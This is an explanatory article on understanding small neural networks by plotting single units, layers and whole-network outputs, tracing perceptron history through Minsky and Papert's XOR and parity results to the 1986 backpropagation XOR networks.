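# Reading Small Feed-Forward Neural Networks as Functions by Plotting Them

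## A neural network as a function that can be drawn

A feed-forward neural network is a mathematical function made of many copies of one simple part. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. "Feed-forward" means that signals run from inputs to outputs with no loops. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network as a function from n inputs to m outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a network that sorts 8-bit images into two classes takes a whole number between 0 and 255 for each pixel and returns either 0 or 1.

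A training procedure, rather than a programmer, usually sets the numbers inside a network. It adjusts them until the outputs come close to the right ones on a set of examples. Most training procedures use backpropagation, a method for computing how the error changes with each number. A network with two inputs and a few parts is small enough to draw in full, unlike the much larger networks inside commercial products.

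In *Layered Neural Networks*, lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, Barber (2004) describes neural networks as "graphical representations of functions". The usual diagram has a box or circle for each part of the network and a line for each connection. It shows which parts feed into which, but seeing the shape of the function requires plotting its values.

### One unit

The simple part is the unit, also known as an artificial neuron. It computes

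y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The unit adds a constant b, the bias, to the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the total is its pre-activation. A fixed curve f, the activation function, turns the pre-activation into the unit's output y, also called its activity. Writers use the word "activation" on its own in different ways. Barber uses it for the total before the curve is applied, while Michael Nielsen uses it for the output afterward in *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

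Four activation functions account for most of the small networks that people have plotted. The step function is 0 for negative pre-activations and 1 from zero on. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) for a pre-activation a, rounds that jump into an S that rises from near 0 to near 1, passing 0.1 at about −2.2, 0.5 at zero and 0.9 at about 2.2. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is also an S, but it runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at zero. The programmer's blog post *A Geometric Interpretation of Neural Networks* reports that plots made with the two S-curves looked the same once its author had allowed for their different ranges. This is consistent with the identity tanh(a) = 2σ(2a) − 1, where σ is the logistic function. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Jane Street's *Visualizing piecewise linear neural networks* describes its graph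 as two straight sections that meet at the origin. Unlike the other three functions, ReLU never levels off on the right.

Nielsen's chapter shows a logistic unit with one input and sliders for its weight w and bias b. Raising the weight steepens the S-shaped curve until, at a weight of 999, it is practically a step. Changing the bias slides the curve left or right without changing its shape. The middle of the curve is at x = −b/w.

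With two inputs, the graph becomes a surface over a plane. There is very little variety among these surfaces, because their contour lines are always straight and parallel, whatever the activation function. Barber shows this in three lines of algebra. If we move from any input x by a step u at right angles to w, then w·u = 0, and the new pre-activation is w·(x + u) + b = w·x + w·u + b = w·x + b, the same as before. The activity depends only on the pre-activation, so it doesn't change either. The argument holds for any number of inputs, so the activity of a unit with a thousand inputs still varies in only one direction.

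Barber plots a logistic unit with w = (−2.5, 5) and b = 0. Its values at a few inputs are easy to check with a calculator:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activation −2.5x₁ + 5x₂ | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.4) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The first two inputs differ by a step in the direction (2, 1), which is perpendicular to w, and both give an activity of 0.50. The third and fourth differ by a step in the same direction, and both give 0.88.

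The steepness depends on the length of w, which here is √(2.5² + 5²), or about 5.59. Moving one unit in the direction of w adds 5.59 to the pre-activation. The logistic curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when the pre-activation increases by about 4.4, so the slope of the hill is a strip about 0.79 wide. Doubling both weights to (−5, 10) halves the width to 0.39. The bias moves the hill. With b = −2 and the original weights, the line where the activity equals 0.5 shifts by 2/5.59, about 0.36, in the direction of w, and the activity at the origin falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If a classifier outputs "yes" whenever the activity exceeds 0.5, this line is its decision boundary, where the output switches.

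The distance from the origin to a unit's line is the bias divided by the length of w, so two units with equal biases can switch in quite different places. For example, *A Geometric Interpretation of Neural Networks* has a unit with weights (1, 1) and bias 0.1, whose line runs about 0.07 from the origin.

### Layers, and why the curve matters

A layer is a group of units that read the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. A network feeds the activities of one layer to the next as inputs. Layers between the inputs and the output units are hidden layers, and their members are hidden units. If W is the table of weights for a hidden layer, with one row per unit, and V the table for the output layer, the whole network is the single function

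y = g(V f(Wx + b) + c)

where b and c are now lists of biases and f and g are the activation functions of the two layers. A deeper network nests more of the same. Yannacopoulos (2025), in *Methodological approaches in Machine Learning*, defines a neural network in just these terms, as a composition of affine functions (a weighted sum plus a constant) with activation functions.

The output in Barber's next plot is the sum of the activities of two logistic hidden units, one with weights (−5, 10) and bias 0, the other with weights (7, 5) and bias 0.5. Each unit's activity forms a slope, and the two slopes face different directions. At (−1, −1) both activities are close to 0 and the output is 0.01. At (1, 1) both are close to 1 and the output is 1.99. At (1, −1) only the second unit is high, and the output is 0.92. At (−1, 1) the first is high and the second mostly low, and the output is 1.18.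 The surface has a low corner, a high corner and two terraces of intermediate height. A single unit could not produce it, because K hidden units in one layer allow variation along at most K independent directions.

All of this depends on the activation function's not being a straight line. Suppose the hidden units pass on their pre-activations unchanged, and the output unit does too. Then

V(Wx + b) + c = (VW)x + (Vb + c)

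and the right-hand side is a single layer with weights VW and biases Vb + c. Numbers make the collapse plain. Let two hidden units compute h₁ = 2x + 1 and h₂ = −x + 3, and let the output be 3h₁ + h₂ − 2. Multiplied out, that is 5x + 4, which one unit with weight 5 and bias 4 computes just as well. A third or a thirtieth linear layer would collapse in the same way.

With the same weights but ReLU applied to both hidden units, the first unit outputs zero for every x below −0.5, and the second outputs zero for every x above 3. The network's graph then has slope −1 up to x = −0.5, slope 5 from there to x = 3, and slope 6 beyond. No single linear layer can produce this bent graph. Each straight stretch lies over a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*,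 says that hidden layers overcome the "linear barrier" only when each one applies a nonlinear activation function to its weighted sums.

With S-shaped activation functions, how nonlinear the network is depends on the size of its weights. The middle of the S is nearly straight, and units with small weights stay within it, so a stack of them computes something close to a linear function. In *Geometry of Hidden Units*, lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, Blair (2018) contrasts this with large weights, which turn the units into near-steps and make learning very slow. Blair adds that with typical weights, a two-layer network stays close to linear, with limited nonlinearity.

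### Four kinds of picture

Barber's two-unit network is small enough to draw in every way that researchers commonly use.

A **response plot** shows one unit's activity against the network's inputs, as a curve for one input and as a surface or shaded map for two. For the first hidden unit, it is the hillside already described, rising in the direction (−5, 10). The plot doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that activity. According to University of Toronto lecture slides, the meaning of a high activity in one of an image classifier's 300 hidden units depends on that unit's connections to the output layer. In Barber's network, the output adds the first unit's activity. If the output weight were −1, the network would subtract that activity, but the response plot would look the same.

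A **weight diagram** shows the weights themselves. The best-known version is the Hinton diagram, named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, which draws each weight as a square whose area shows the weight's size and whose colour shows its sign. *Preliminary Research*, a Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) project report on older drawing methods, objects that people misjudge areas more easily than lengths and that a Hinton diagram does not show how the units connect. The bond diagram of 1990 does show the connections, drawing the weights as triangles on the lines between units and the biases as circles. Neither diagram shows how active each unit is for a given input, which, according to the report, makes it hard to work out how a network solves a particular problem.

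Weight diagrams also omit the activation function, which can change the output a great deal. Barber plots the same two hidden units again with a bell-shaped curve, e^(−a²/2), instead of the logistic one. The hillsides become two ridges that cross near the origin. The two networks would have identical weight diagrams, but at (1, 1) the logistic version reaches 1.99 while the bell-shaped version is practically zero.

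The **hidden-space plot** uses the activities of a hidden layer as its axes instead of the inputs, and each input becomes a point. In Barber's network, the input (1, 1) lands at (0.99, 1.00), and (1, −1) lands at (0.00, 0.92). *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016) describes a layer's activities as an alternative representation of the input. Plotting them makes the last step of the computation easy to see. All inputs with an output of 1.5 lie on a bent curve in the input plane, but on the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5 in the hidden space.

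In a plot of the hidden space, a point no longer shows which input it came from unless someone labels or colours it, and regions that none of the tried inputs map to stay blank. The blog post *Visualizing the Learning of a Neural Network Geometrically* notes that the plot is complete only when the layer has two or three units. For a layer of a hundred units, Olah (2015), in *Visualizing Representations*, has to reduce the hidden space to fewer dimensions before plotting it, so the picture shows the effects of that reduction as well as the network.

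A **plot of the whole network's output** shows the finished function, here the surface with its two terraces. *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network* (Plate et al., 2000) describes such a method, which uses only the relation between inputs and outputs. The method therefore works for any predictive statistical model but cannot show what each hidden unit contributes.

Even the finished function is hard to draw when a network has many inputs. In *Coloring black boxes*, Duch (2018) considers a faithful picture impossible in such cases and instead plots the network's outputs for the training examples. His main example uses 13 chemical measurements from each of 178 Italian wines to classify the wines into three grape varieties. He plots each wine as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the varieties. Two of his networks made no errors on the training wines,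 and both plots showed almost every wine in its correct corner. One network did markedly worse than the other on new wines, but the only warning in its plot was a few isolated points.

### What "black box" means here

Engineers ordinarily call a device a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its mechanism. A neural network on one's own computer is different because every weight and bias can be read. In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) attribute the difficulty of understanding a network to the large number of real-valued parameters that encode what it has learned, which people cannot easily take in. A person can therefore read every parameter without seeing what they jointly compute.

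Even Barber's network shows a little of this. The nine numbers −5, 10, 0, 7, 5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0 describe it completely. A reader can use them to calculate the exact output for any input in under a minute, but few people would look at the list and see a surface with a low corner, a high corner and two terraces between them.

The list of numbers that describes a function is also not unique. The logistic function of −a is 1 minus the logistic function of a, so one can reverse the signs of the first unit's weights, to (5, −10), change its output weight from 1 to −1, and raise the output bias from 0 to 1 without changing the function. Swapping the two hidden units does not change it either. For a network with ten logistic hidden units in one layer, such reversals and swaps generally yield about 3.7 billion different lists for the same function. Duch observed a related effect in practice, where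 training runs that began from different random weights could end with similar-looking output plots but significantly different weights.

Instead of plotting a network, one can translate it into logical rules of the form "if this measurement is above 3 and that one below 7, answer yes". Duch objects that crisp rules have to cut the input space into boxes, which distorts the network's actual decision boundaries. A slanted boundary like that of Barber's first unit would become a staircase.

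## The perceptron drawn as a line, 1957–1969

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described the ancestor of today's unit in 1943. Its inputs are either on (1) or off (0), and it outputs 1 when enough of them are on to reach a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and a threshold of 1 gives OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. McCulloch and Pitts showed that such idealized neurons could compute any logical function, as the online chapter *Historical Context and Timeline* recounts. But their networks don't learn, so a designer has to choose every connection and threshold.

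Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted a network that began with largely random wiring and learned the rest. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he classed the McCulloch–Pitts models as "logical contrivances for performing particular algorithms" and doubted that refining them would ever explain biological intelligence. He simulated his alternative on an IBM 704 computer in 1957, and his group then built it in hardware as the Mark I.

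### The machine

The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes three kinds of unit. The 400 sensory units are light detectors in a 20 × 20 grid, the "retina", mounted where the film would go in a camera. They turn a picture into a pattern of ons and offs. The 512 association units, now called hidden units, each take input from some of the sensory units and apply a threshold. Eight response units take input from the association units and give the answers, each 0 or 1.

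Training changed only the weights between the association units and the response units. The wiring from the retina to the association units was effectively random and fixed. Each adjustable weight was stored as the position of a potentiometer (a variable resistor), which a small motor turned at no more than a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. The 512 potentiometers and their motors took up a whole room, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991).

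Olazaran gives a small example of the fixed layer. Four association units each read three points of the retina, two with weight +1 and one with weight −1, and each has a threshold of 2. A triangle switches on the second and third units, and a square switches on the third and fourth, so the response unit receives (0, 1, 1, 0) for the triangle and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the square. Weights of (0, 1, 0, −1) with no bias separate the two, giving pre-activations of 1 and −1. Because the response unit receives only these lists, the machine groups pictures by the retinal points they share, not by their shape. The same triangle in another corner of the retina could produce a very different list.

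The operators trained the Mark I to sort flat patterns into classes. The manual lists position, geometric form, size and frequency of occurrence among the properties the machine could use. Murray (1961), a colleague at the laboratory, reported experiments on operations he considered typical of interpreting aerial photographs.

### The learning rule

In Rosenblatt's models of 1958, association units generally gained strength by being active. In 1960 he published a rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. If t is the right answer for an input, y the unit's output and η a fixed step size, the rule is

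wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ  and  b ← b + η(t − y)

When the output y matches the target t, t − y is zero and nothing changes. When the unit outputs 0 instead of 1, the rule adds a multiple of the input to the weights, and when it outputs 1 instead of 0, the rule subtracts it. Weights on inputs that are 0 do not change. The bias behaves like a weight on an extra input that is always 1.

The Mark I's operators did something close to this by hand. They showed the machine a picture and flipped a switch beside each response unit whose output was wrong. Feedback then drove the motors of the active association units, and the operators checked every few seconds whether the output had changed.

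A unit with two inputs is small enough to train on paper. For AND, the inputs are the corners of a square, and the correct output is 0 at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 at (1, 1). Both weights and the bias start at zero, η is 1, and training cycles through the corners in that order. Every pre-activation is zero at the start, and the step function outputs 1 at zero, so the unit initially outputs 1 everywhere. The table gives the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 after each update.

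| Update | Corner answered wrongly | Line after the update | Corners now answered 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0x₁ + 0x₂ − 1 = 0 (no such points) | none |
| 2 | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | all four |
| 3 | (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0 | all but (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | x₁ − 2 = 0 | none |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0 | all but (0, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 1) | 2x₁ − 2 = 0 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| 7 | (1, 0) | x₁ − 3 = 0 | none |
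| 8 | (1, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 = 0 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| 9 | (1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − 3 = 0 | none |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 = 0 | all but (0, 0) |
| 11 | (0, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ − 3 = 0 | (1, 1) |

The next pass through the corners produces no mistakes, so the line stays where it is. The line does not improve steadily before then. Updates 4, 7 and 9 move it entirely outside the square, and update 10 raises the number of wrong corners from one to two. The final line is poor by most standards because it runs exactly through (1, 1), where the pre-activation of 0 is only just enough. The rule stops at any line that gives the right answers, however narrowly. Olazaran's hand-set AND unit, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, has the line x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 = 0, which is about 0.35 from the nearest corners.

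### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt proved that the rule always reaches a solution after a finite number of updates if the two classes are linearly separable. With two inputs, this means that some straight line separates all the examples with answer 1 from all those with answer 0. With more inputs, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The result holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, provided that each example keeps recurring.

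The usual proof compares the current list (w₁, w₂, b) with a list known to work. For AND, one such list is (2, 2, −3), which gives pre-activations of −3, −1, −1 and 1 at the four corners.

- Each update adds or subtracts (x₁, x₂, 1), so it raises 2w₁ + 2w₂ − 3b by at least 1. After k updates this quantity is at least k.
- The rule acts only when the current pre-activation is zero or has the wrong sign, so each update raises w₁² + w₂² + b² by at most 3. After k updates the length of the current list is at most √(3k).
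- The quantity 2w₁ + 2w₂ − 3b can't exceed the length of (2, 2, −3), which is √17, times the length of the current list. So k ≤ √17 × √(3k), and k is at most 51.

The run above needed 11. The theorem does not help in deciding whether a solution exists, and a long run of failures proves nothing unless one knows the bound. For a single unit with a given list of examples, this means deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which linear programming can do efficiently. Olazaran therefore seems to be mistaken in calling the decision exponentially intractable in this case.

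### Four corners that no line can divide

Exclusive-or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. On the square, the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) should give 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give 0. Each pair lies at the ends of a diagonal, and the diagonals cross at the centre. If both corners of a pair were on one side of a line, the whole diagonal between them would be on that side, including the centre. No line can separate the two pairs, because the centre would have to be on both sides of it.

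The algebra is just as short. A unit that computed XOR would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- at (0, 0): b < 0
- at (0, 1): w₂ + b ≥ 0
- at (1, 0): w₁ + b ≥ 0
- at (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the middle two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, but adding the outer two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights and bias can satisfy all four.

The learning rule never converges on this task from the same starting point as before. From the third pass on, the unit misclassifies every corner when it is presented, and the line cycles through four positions: x₁ = −1, x₂ = x₁, x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0.

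XOR and its opposite are the only two of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs that a single unit cannot compute. The share it can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. With three inputs, a single unit can compute 104 of the 256 functions, and with four inputs, 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. Researchers knew about these limitations by 1961, when a review by J. K. Hawkins, quoted by Olazaran, used XOR as its example and called them "extremely severe".

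### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The machines in their proofs have a retina, one layer of fixed association units and one response unit with adjustable weights. An association unit may compute any yes-or-no function of the retinal points it reads, but the number of points it may read is restricted. A perceptron's "order" is the largest number of points that any of its association units reads. Olazaran reports that an association unit read about ten points in many of Rosenblatt's systems.

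Parity is whether the number of lit points is odd, and XOR is parity for two points. In one of their main results, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron for the parity of n points must have order n, so at least one association unit has to take input from the entire retina.

The argument reduces a problem with n inputs to a curve that one can sketch. Swapping points of the retina doesn't change parity, so averaging a parity perceptron over all such rearrangements gives another parity perceptron. The response unit's averaged pre-activation depends only on m, the number of lit points, and if the perceptron has order k, it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. Plotted against m, it has to be below zero at 0, at or above zero at 1, below zero at 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial that changes sides n times has degree at least n. For XOR, n is 2, and a polynomial of degree 1 is a straight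 line, which can't go up and come back down.

Their other well-known result is that the order a perceptron needs to tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, grows with the size of the retina. The proof uses figures whose connectedness depends on the parity of a set of points, so a low-order perceptron for connectedness would also yield one for parity. Some visual tasks are easier. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, points out that a small perceptron of this kind can easily tell triangles from squares.

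These theorems are consistent with Rosenblatt's earlier proof that a perceptron with one adjustable layer can compute any classification, including parity, if it has enough association units and no limit on what they read. One association unit for every possible picture would be enough, but the number of possible pictures on the Mark I's retina has 121 digits. H. D. Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, complained in a review that Minsky and Papert had studied a severely limited class of machines. The complaint is fair as a description of the book's scope, but people were building networks of simple, local detectors.

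### The missing rule

Minsky and Papert also knew that hidden units with suitable weights remove the XOR obstacle. Hawkins's review had made the same point about layered circuits in general, in the same journal volume as a major article by Minsky. But nobody had a dependable way to train such units, because the perceptron rule needs a right answer t for each unit it adjusts. The task supplies t for the output unit but not for the hidden units.

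Rosenblatt's 1962 list of open problems included an efficient way to train the earlier connections. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published another training rule for single-layer networks in 1960. Widrow's group at Stanford also looked for a rule that would work on two adjustable layers, but he told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Minsky and Papert expected the extension to more layers to be sterile.

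Research on neural networks shrank in the years that followed, and people still disagree about how much the book contributed. Expectations had been very high. In 1958 the *New York Times*, as quoted by the Open University, reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The university also repeats an account in which *Perceptrons* exposed the weaknesses and ended the generous funding. Papert's recollection gives this some support. He admits to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and says that part of the motive was annoyance at money and effort going into misleading applications. But he denies trying to kill the field. He says that more than half of the book is about surprising things perceptrons can do, and that readers took it to prove far more than it did.

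On the other account, the field had already stalled. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view that neural networks fell out of favour mainly because no one could work out how to train several layers. Widrow's case fits this well. He says he turned to adaptive antennas around 1965, four years before the book came out, because the antennas worked and the networks didn't. The Open University also notes that the cuts were not limited to perceptrons, and it is hard to see why a book about perceptrons would have caused the wider cuts.

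In a later article, Olazaran adds a third factor, the rise of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. He argues that the belief that neural networks had to be abandoned became the official reading of the debate because it helped legitimize this rival approach. The evidence suggests to me that there was no single cause, but the lack of a training rule came first and would have held the field back even without the book.

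### What the line leaves out

For a single unit with two inputs and a step function, the line shows the whole computation once we mark which side gives 1. The drawing omits the scale of the weights and bias, but scale doesn't affect the unit's output. In the table, the weights and bias after update 10 are double those after update 3, yet the line is the same and the two units agree on every input. In a logistic unit, the same doubling would change the output everywhere except on the line.

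The Mark I could not be drawn this way. If its operators divided the 512 association units evenly between two response units, each response unit's boundary was a flat surface in 256 dimensions. Even a perfect view of that surface would show only the last step, after the random wiring had turned the input image into a list of on and off values.

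## The XOR network of 1986 with every unit plotted

The perceptron rule could not train hidden units because a task supplies no right answers for them. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that a hidden unit can learn without a right answer, using only whether more activity in that unit would raise or lower the network's error, and how steeply. Backpropagation works this out from the weights that lead out of the unit. The paper is chapter 8 of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a book on neural-network models of the mind.

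Paul Werbos had already described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral dissertation, and the 1986 chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with similar work in 1985. The chapter also prints the weights of several small networks after training, so anyone with a calculator can check what each unit does.

### Backpropagation

Training needs a measure of error. For one input pattern, the chapter uses

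E = ½ Σ (t − y)²

where t and y are a unit's target and activity, as in the perceptron rule, and the sum runs over the output units. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces E, in proportion to the slope ∂E/∂w. This is gradient descent.

The chain rule of calculus splits the slope into two factors. Suppose a weight w carries an activity x into a unit whose pre-activation is a. Raising w by a tiny amount raises a by x times that amount, so ∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂a)·x. The chapter's name for −∂E/∂a is the unit's error signal, δ. With a step size η, every weight in the network then changes by

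Δw = ηδx

The perceptron rule has the same form, with t − y in place of δ. The formula for δ depends on where the unit is:

- for an output unit, δ = (t − y) f′(a)
- for a hidden unit, δ = f′(a) Σ δₖwₖ

Here f′(a) is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current pre-activation. In the second formula, the sum runs over the units k that receive the hidden unit's activity, and wₖ is the weight on the connection to unit k. A hidden unit's error signal depends on the error signals in the next layer, so the calculation starts at the output and works backward. It takes about as much computation as running the network forward.

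The step function's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, so no usable error signal would get through. A straight line has a usable slope, but linear hidden units don't let the network compute anything new. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, whose slope is y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activity. The slope is largest, 0.25, at y = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as y approaches 0 or 1. Because a logistic unit can't reach 0 or 1 with finite weights, they set the targets to 0.1 and 0.9 instead.

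One update shows how the error signals of a hidden unit and an output unit can have opposite signs. The example network has a single hidden unit, and its inputs also connect directly to the output unit. The hidden unit has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. The output unit has weights 1 and 1 from the inputs, −1 from the hidden unit, and bias −1. For the input (1, 1), the hidden activity is 0.73 and the output is 0.57, although the target is 0.1. The output unit's error signal is (0.1 − 0.57) × 0.57 × 0.43, or about −0.115, so its weights and bias all decrease. The hidden unit's signal is 0.73 × 0.27 × (−0.115) × (−1), or about +0.023. It is positive because the hidden unit lowers the output, so more hidden activity would bring the output closer to the target. With η = 0.5, the update reduces the output from 0.57 to 0.51.

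Rumelhart and colleagues started with small random weights because two hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical error signals and stay identical.

### The trained network

The chapter's XOR network has exactly the layout of this example. Training took 558 sweeps through the four input patterns with η = 0.5, and it ended with

h = σ(2.2 − 6.4x₁ − 6.4x₂)
y = σ(6.3 − 4.2x₁ − 4.2x₂ − 9.4h)

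where σ is the logistic function, h the hidden activity and y the output. One of these numbers is a reconstruction. In a scan of the report version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams issued in September 1985, the hidden bias has lost its first digit and appears as ".2". The other weights settle the matter fairly well. A bias of 1.2 would give an output of 0.28 at (0, 0), and 3.2 would give 0.06, while 2.2 gives 0.10, which is the target.

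| Input | Hidden pre-activation | Hidden activity | Output pre-activation | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The output unit has a positive bias of 6.3, so it is on unless something turns it off. At (0, 0) the hidden unit turns it off, because the hidden unit is active only when both inputs are off. At (1, 1) the two direct connections from the inputs turn it off, because their combined inhibition, 4.2 + 4.2, exceeds the bias. One direct connection is too weak to do this, so the output stays on at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

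The hidden unit's response plot shows a steep slope that separates one corner of the square from the rest. The unit's activity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 across a strip about 0.49 wide, and equals 0.5 on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.34.

The output's response plot is a ridge. It rises and then falls, which a single unit's surface can't do. Both inputs have the same weight into each unit they connect to, so the output depends only on their sum, and a single curve describes the whole surface. The output is about 0.10 when the sum is 0, passes 0.5 at a sum of 0.33, peaks at 0.92 at a sum of 0.74, and drops below 0.5 again at a sum of 1.50. The corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a sum of 1, so they lie a little past the peak.

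The plot shows that the output rises again outside the square, which the table does not show. As the sum falls below zero, the output passes 0.5 at a sum of about −0.74 and reaches 0.995 at (−1, −1). The hidden unit can subtract at most 9.4, but the direct connections keep adding 4.2 for every unit by which the sum decreases. Training used only the four corners of the square, so nothing in it favoured any particular behaviour outside.

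The chapter describes this network as "a sort of mirror image" of one that its authors set by hand. In the hand-set version, the hidden unit comes on only at (1, 1), and the output unit has weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5. Replacing each input x with 1 − x leaves XOR unchanged and turns the hand-set output weights into −1, −1 and −2, with a bias of 1.5. Dividing the trained output weights and bias by 4.2 gives −1, −1, −2.24 and 1.5.

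### Two hidden units

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units and no direct connections, so that the output unit receives only the hidden activities. The clearest solution of this type uses one hidden unit for OR and one for AND. With weights set by hand, it is

h₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)
h₂ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)
y = σ(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

The network's output is 0.01 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0.99 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each hidden unit's response rises toward the corner (1, 1). The OR unit is halfway up along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, and the AND unit is halfway up along x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The output is high in the band between these lines.

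The hidden-space plot shows why one more unit is enough to compute XOR. It places (0, 0) at (0.01, 0.00), (1, 1) at (1.00, 0.99), and both other corners at (0.99, 0.01). The two classes, which no line could separate in the input square, lie on opposite sides of the line h₁ − h₂ = 0.5. The layer makes them separable by discarding the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which XOR doesn't need. The whole input plane maps to a single curve that runs along the bottom of the hidden space and then up its right-hand side.

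The same design extends to parity, the problem Minsky and Papert had used against perceptrons. With n inputs and n hidden units, the first hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. Output weights that alternate in sign then give the right answer. Rumelhart and colleagues say they had not thought of this solution before their networks produced it. After 2,825 presentations of each pattern, one network with four inputs learned an upside-down version, in which the number of active hidden units equaled the number of inputs that were off.

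### The run that got stuck

Gradient descent has no counterpart to the perceptron convergence theorem. With hidden units, the error surface may contain local minima, points where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere. In hundreds of XOR runs, Rumelhart and colleagues had only two failures. Both occurred in networks with two hidden units and ended in the same state.

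The 1985 report gives the weights. Its drawing leaves some doubt about which number belongs to which connection, but the following assignment reproduces the behaviour that Rumelhart and colleagues describe:

h₁ = σ(2.0 − 2.0x₁ + 8x₂)
h₂ = σ(−0.1 + 4.3x₁ + 9.2x₂)
y = σ(−0.8 − 4.5h₁ + 5.3h₂)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
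| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The fault is obvious in the hidden space. Whenever x₂ is on, it drives both hidden units to the top of their range, so (0, 1) and (1, 1) land on the same point. They need opposite answers, but no choice of output weights can separate them. The best compromise is the average of the two targets, 0.5, and the network outputs exactly that because the total input to the output unit is −0.8 − 4.5 + 5.3 = 0.

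The error signals explain why training didn't repair this. At the output unit they are about +0.1 for (0, 1) and −0.1 for (1, 1), so their effects on the output weights cancel. Only changes to the weights into the hidden units could separate the two points. But both hidden units are almost saturated at these inputs. Their slopes y(1 − y) are at most about 0.0003, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so hardly any error signal reaches those weights.

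This state came after 6,587 presentations of each pattern with η = 0.25, and further training only made the weights larger. The network escaped when η was 0.5 or above, which makes it doubtful that this was a strict local minimum. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, claims to prove that the XOR problem has none. On that view, the run had probably reached a nearly level plateau that extends towards infinitely large weights, where the slope was too slight for small steps to make progress. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima* (1996) proves that the only minima of the network with one hidden unit and direct connections have zero error. This is consistent with the chapter's results, in which that layout never failed.

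### Different weights, same function

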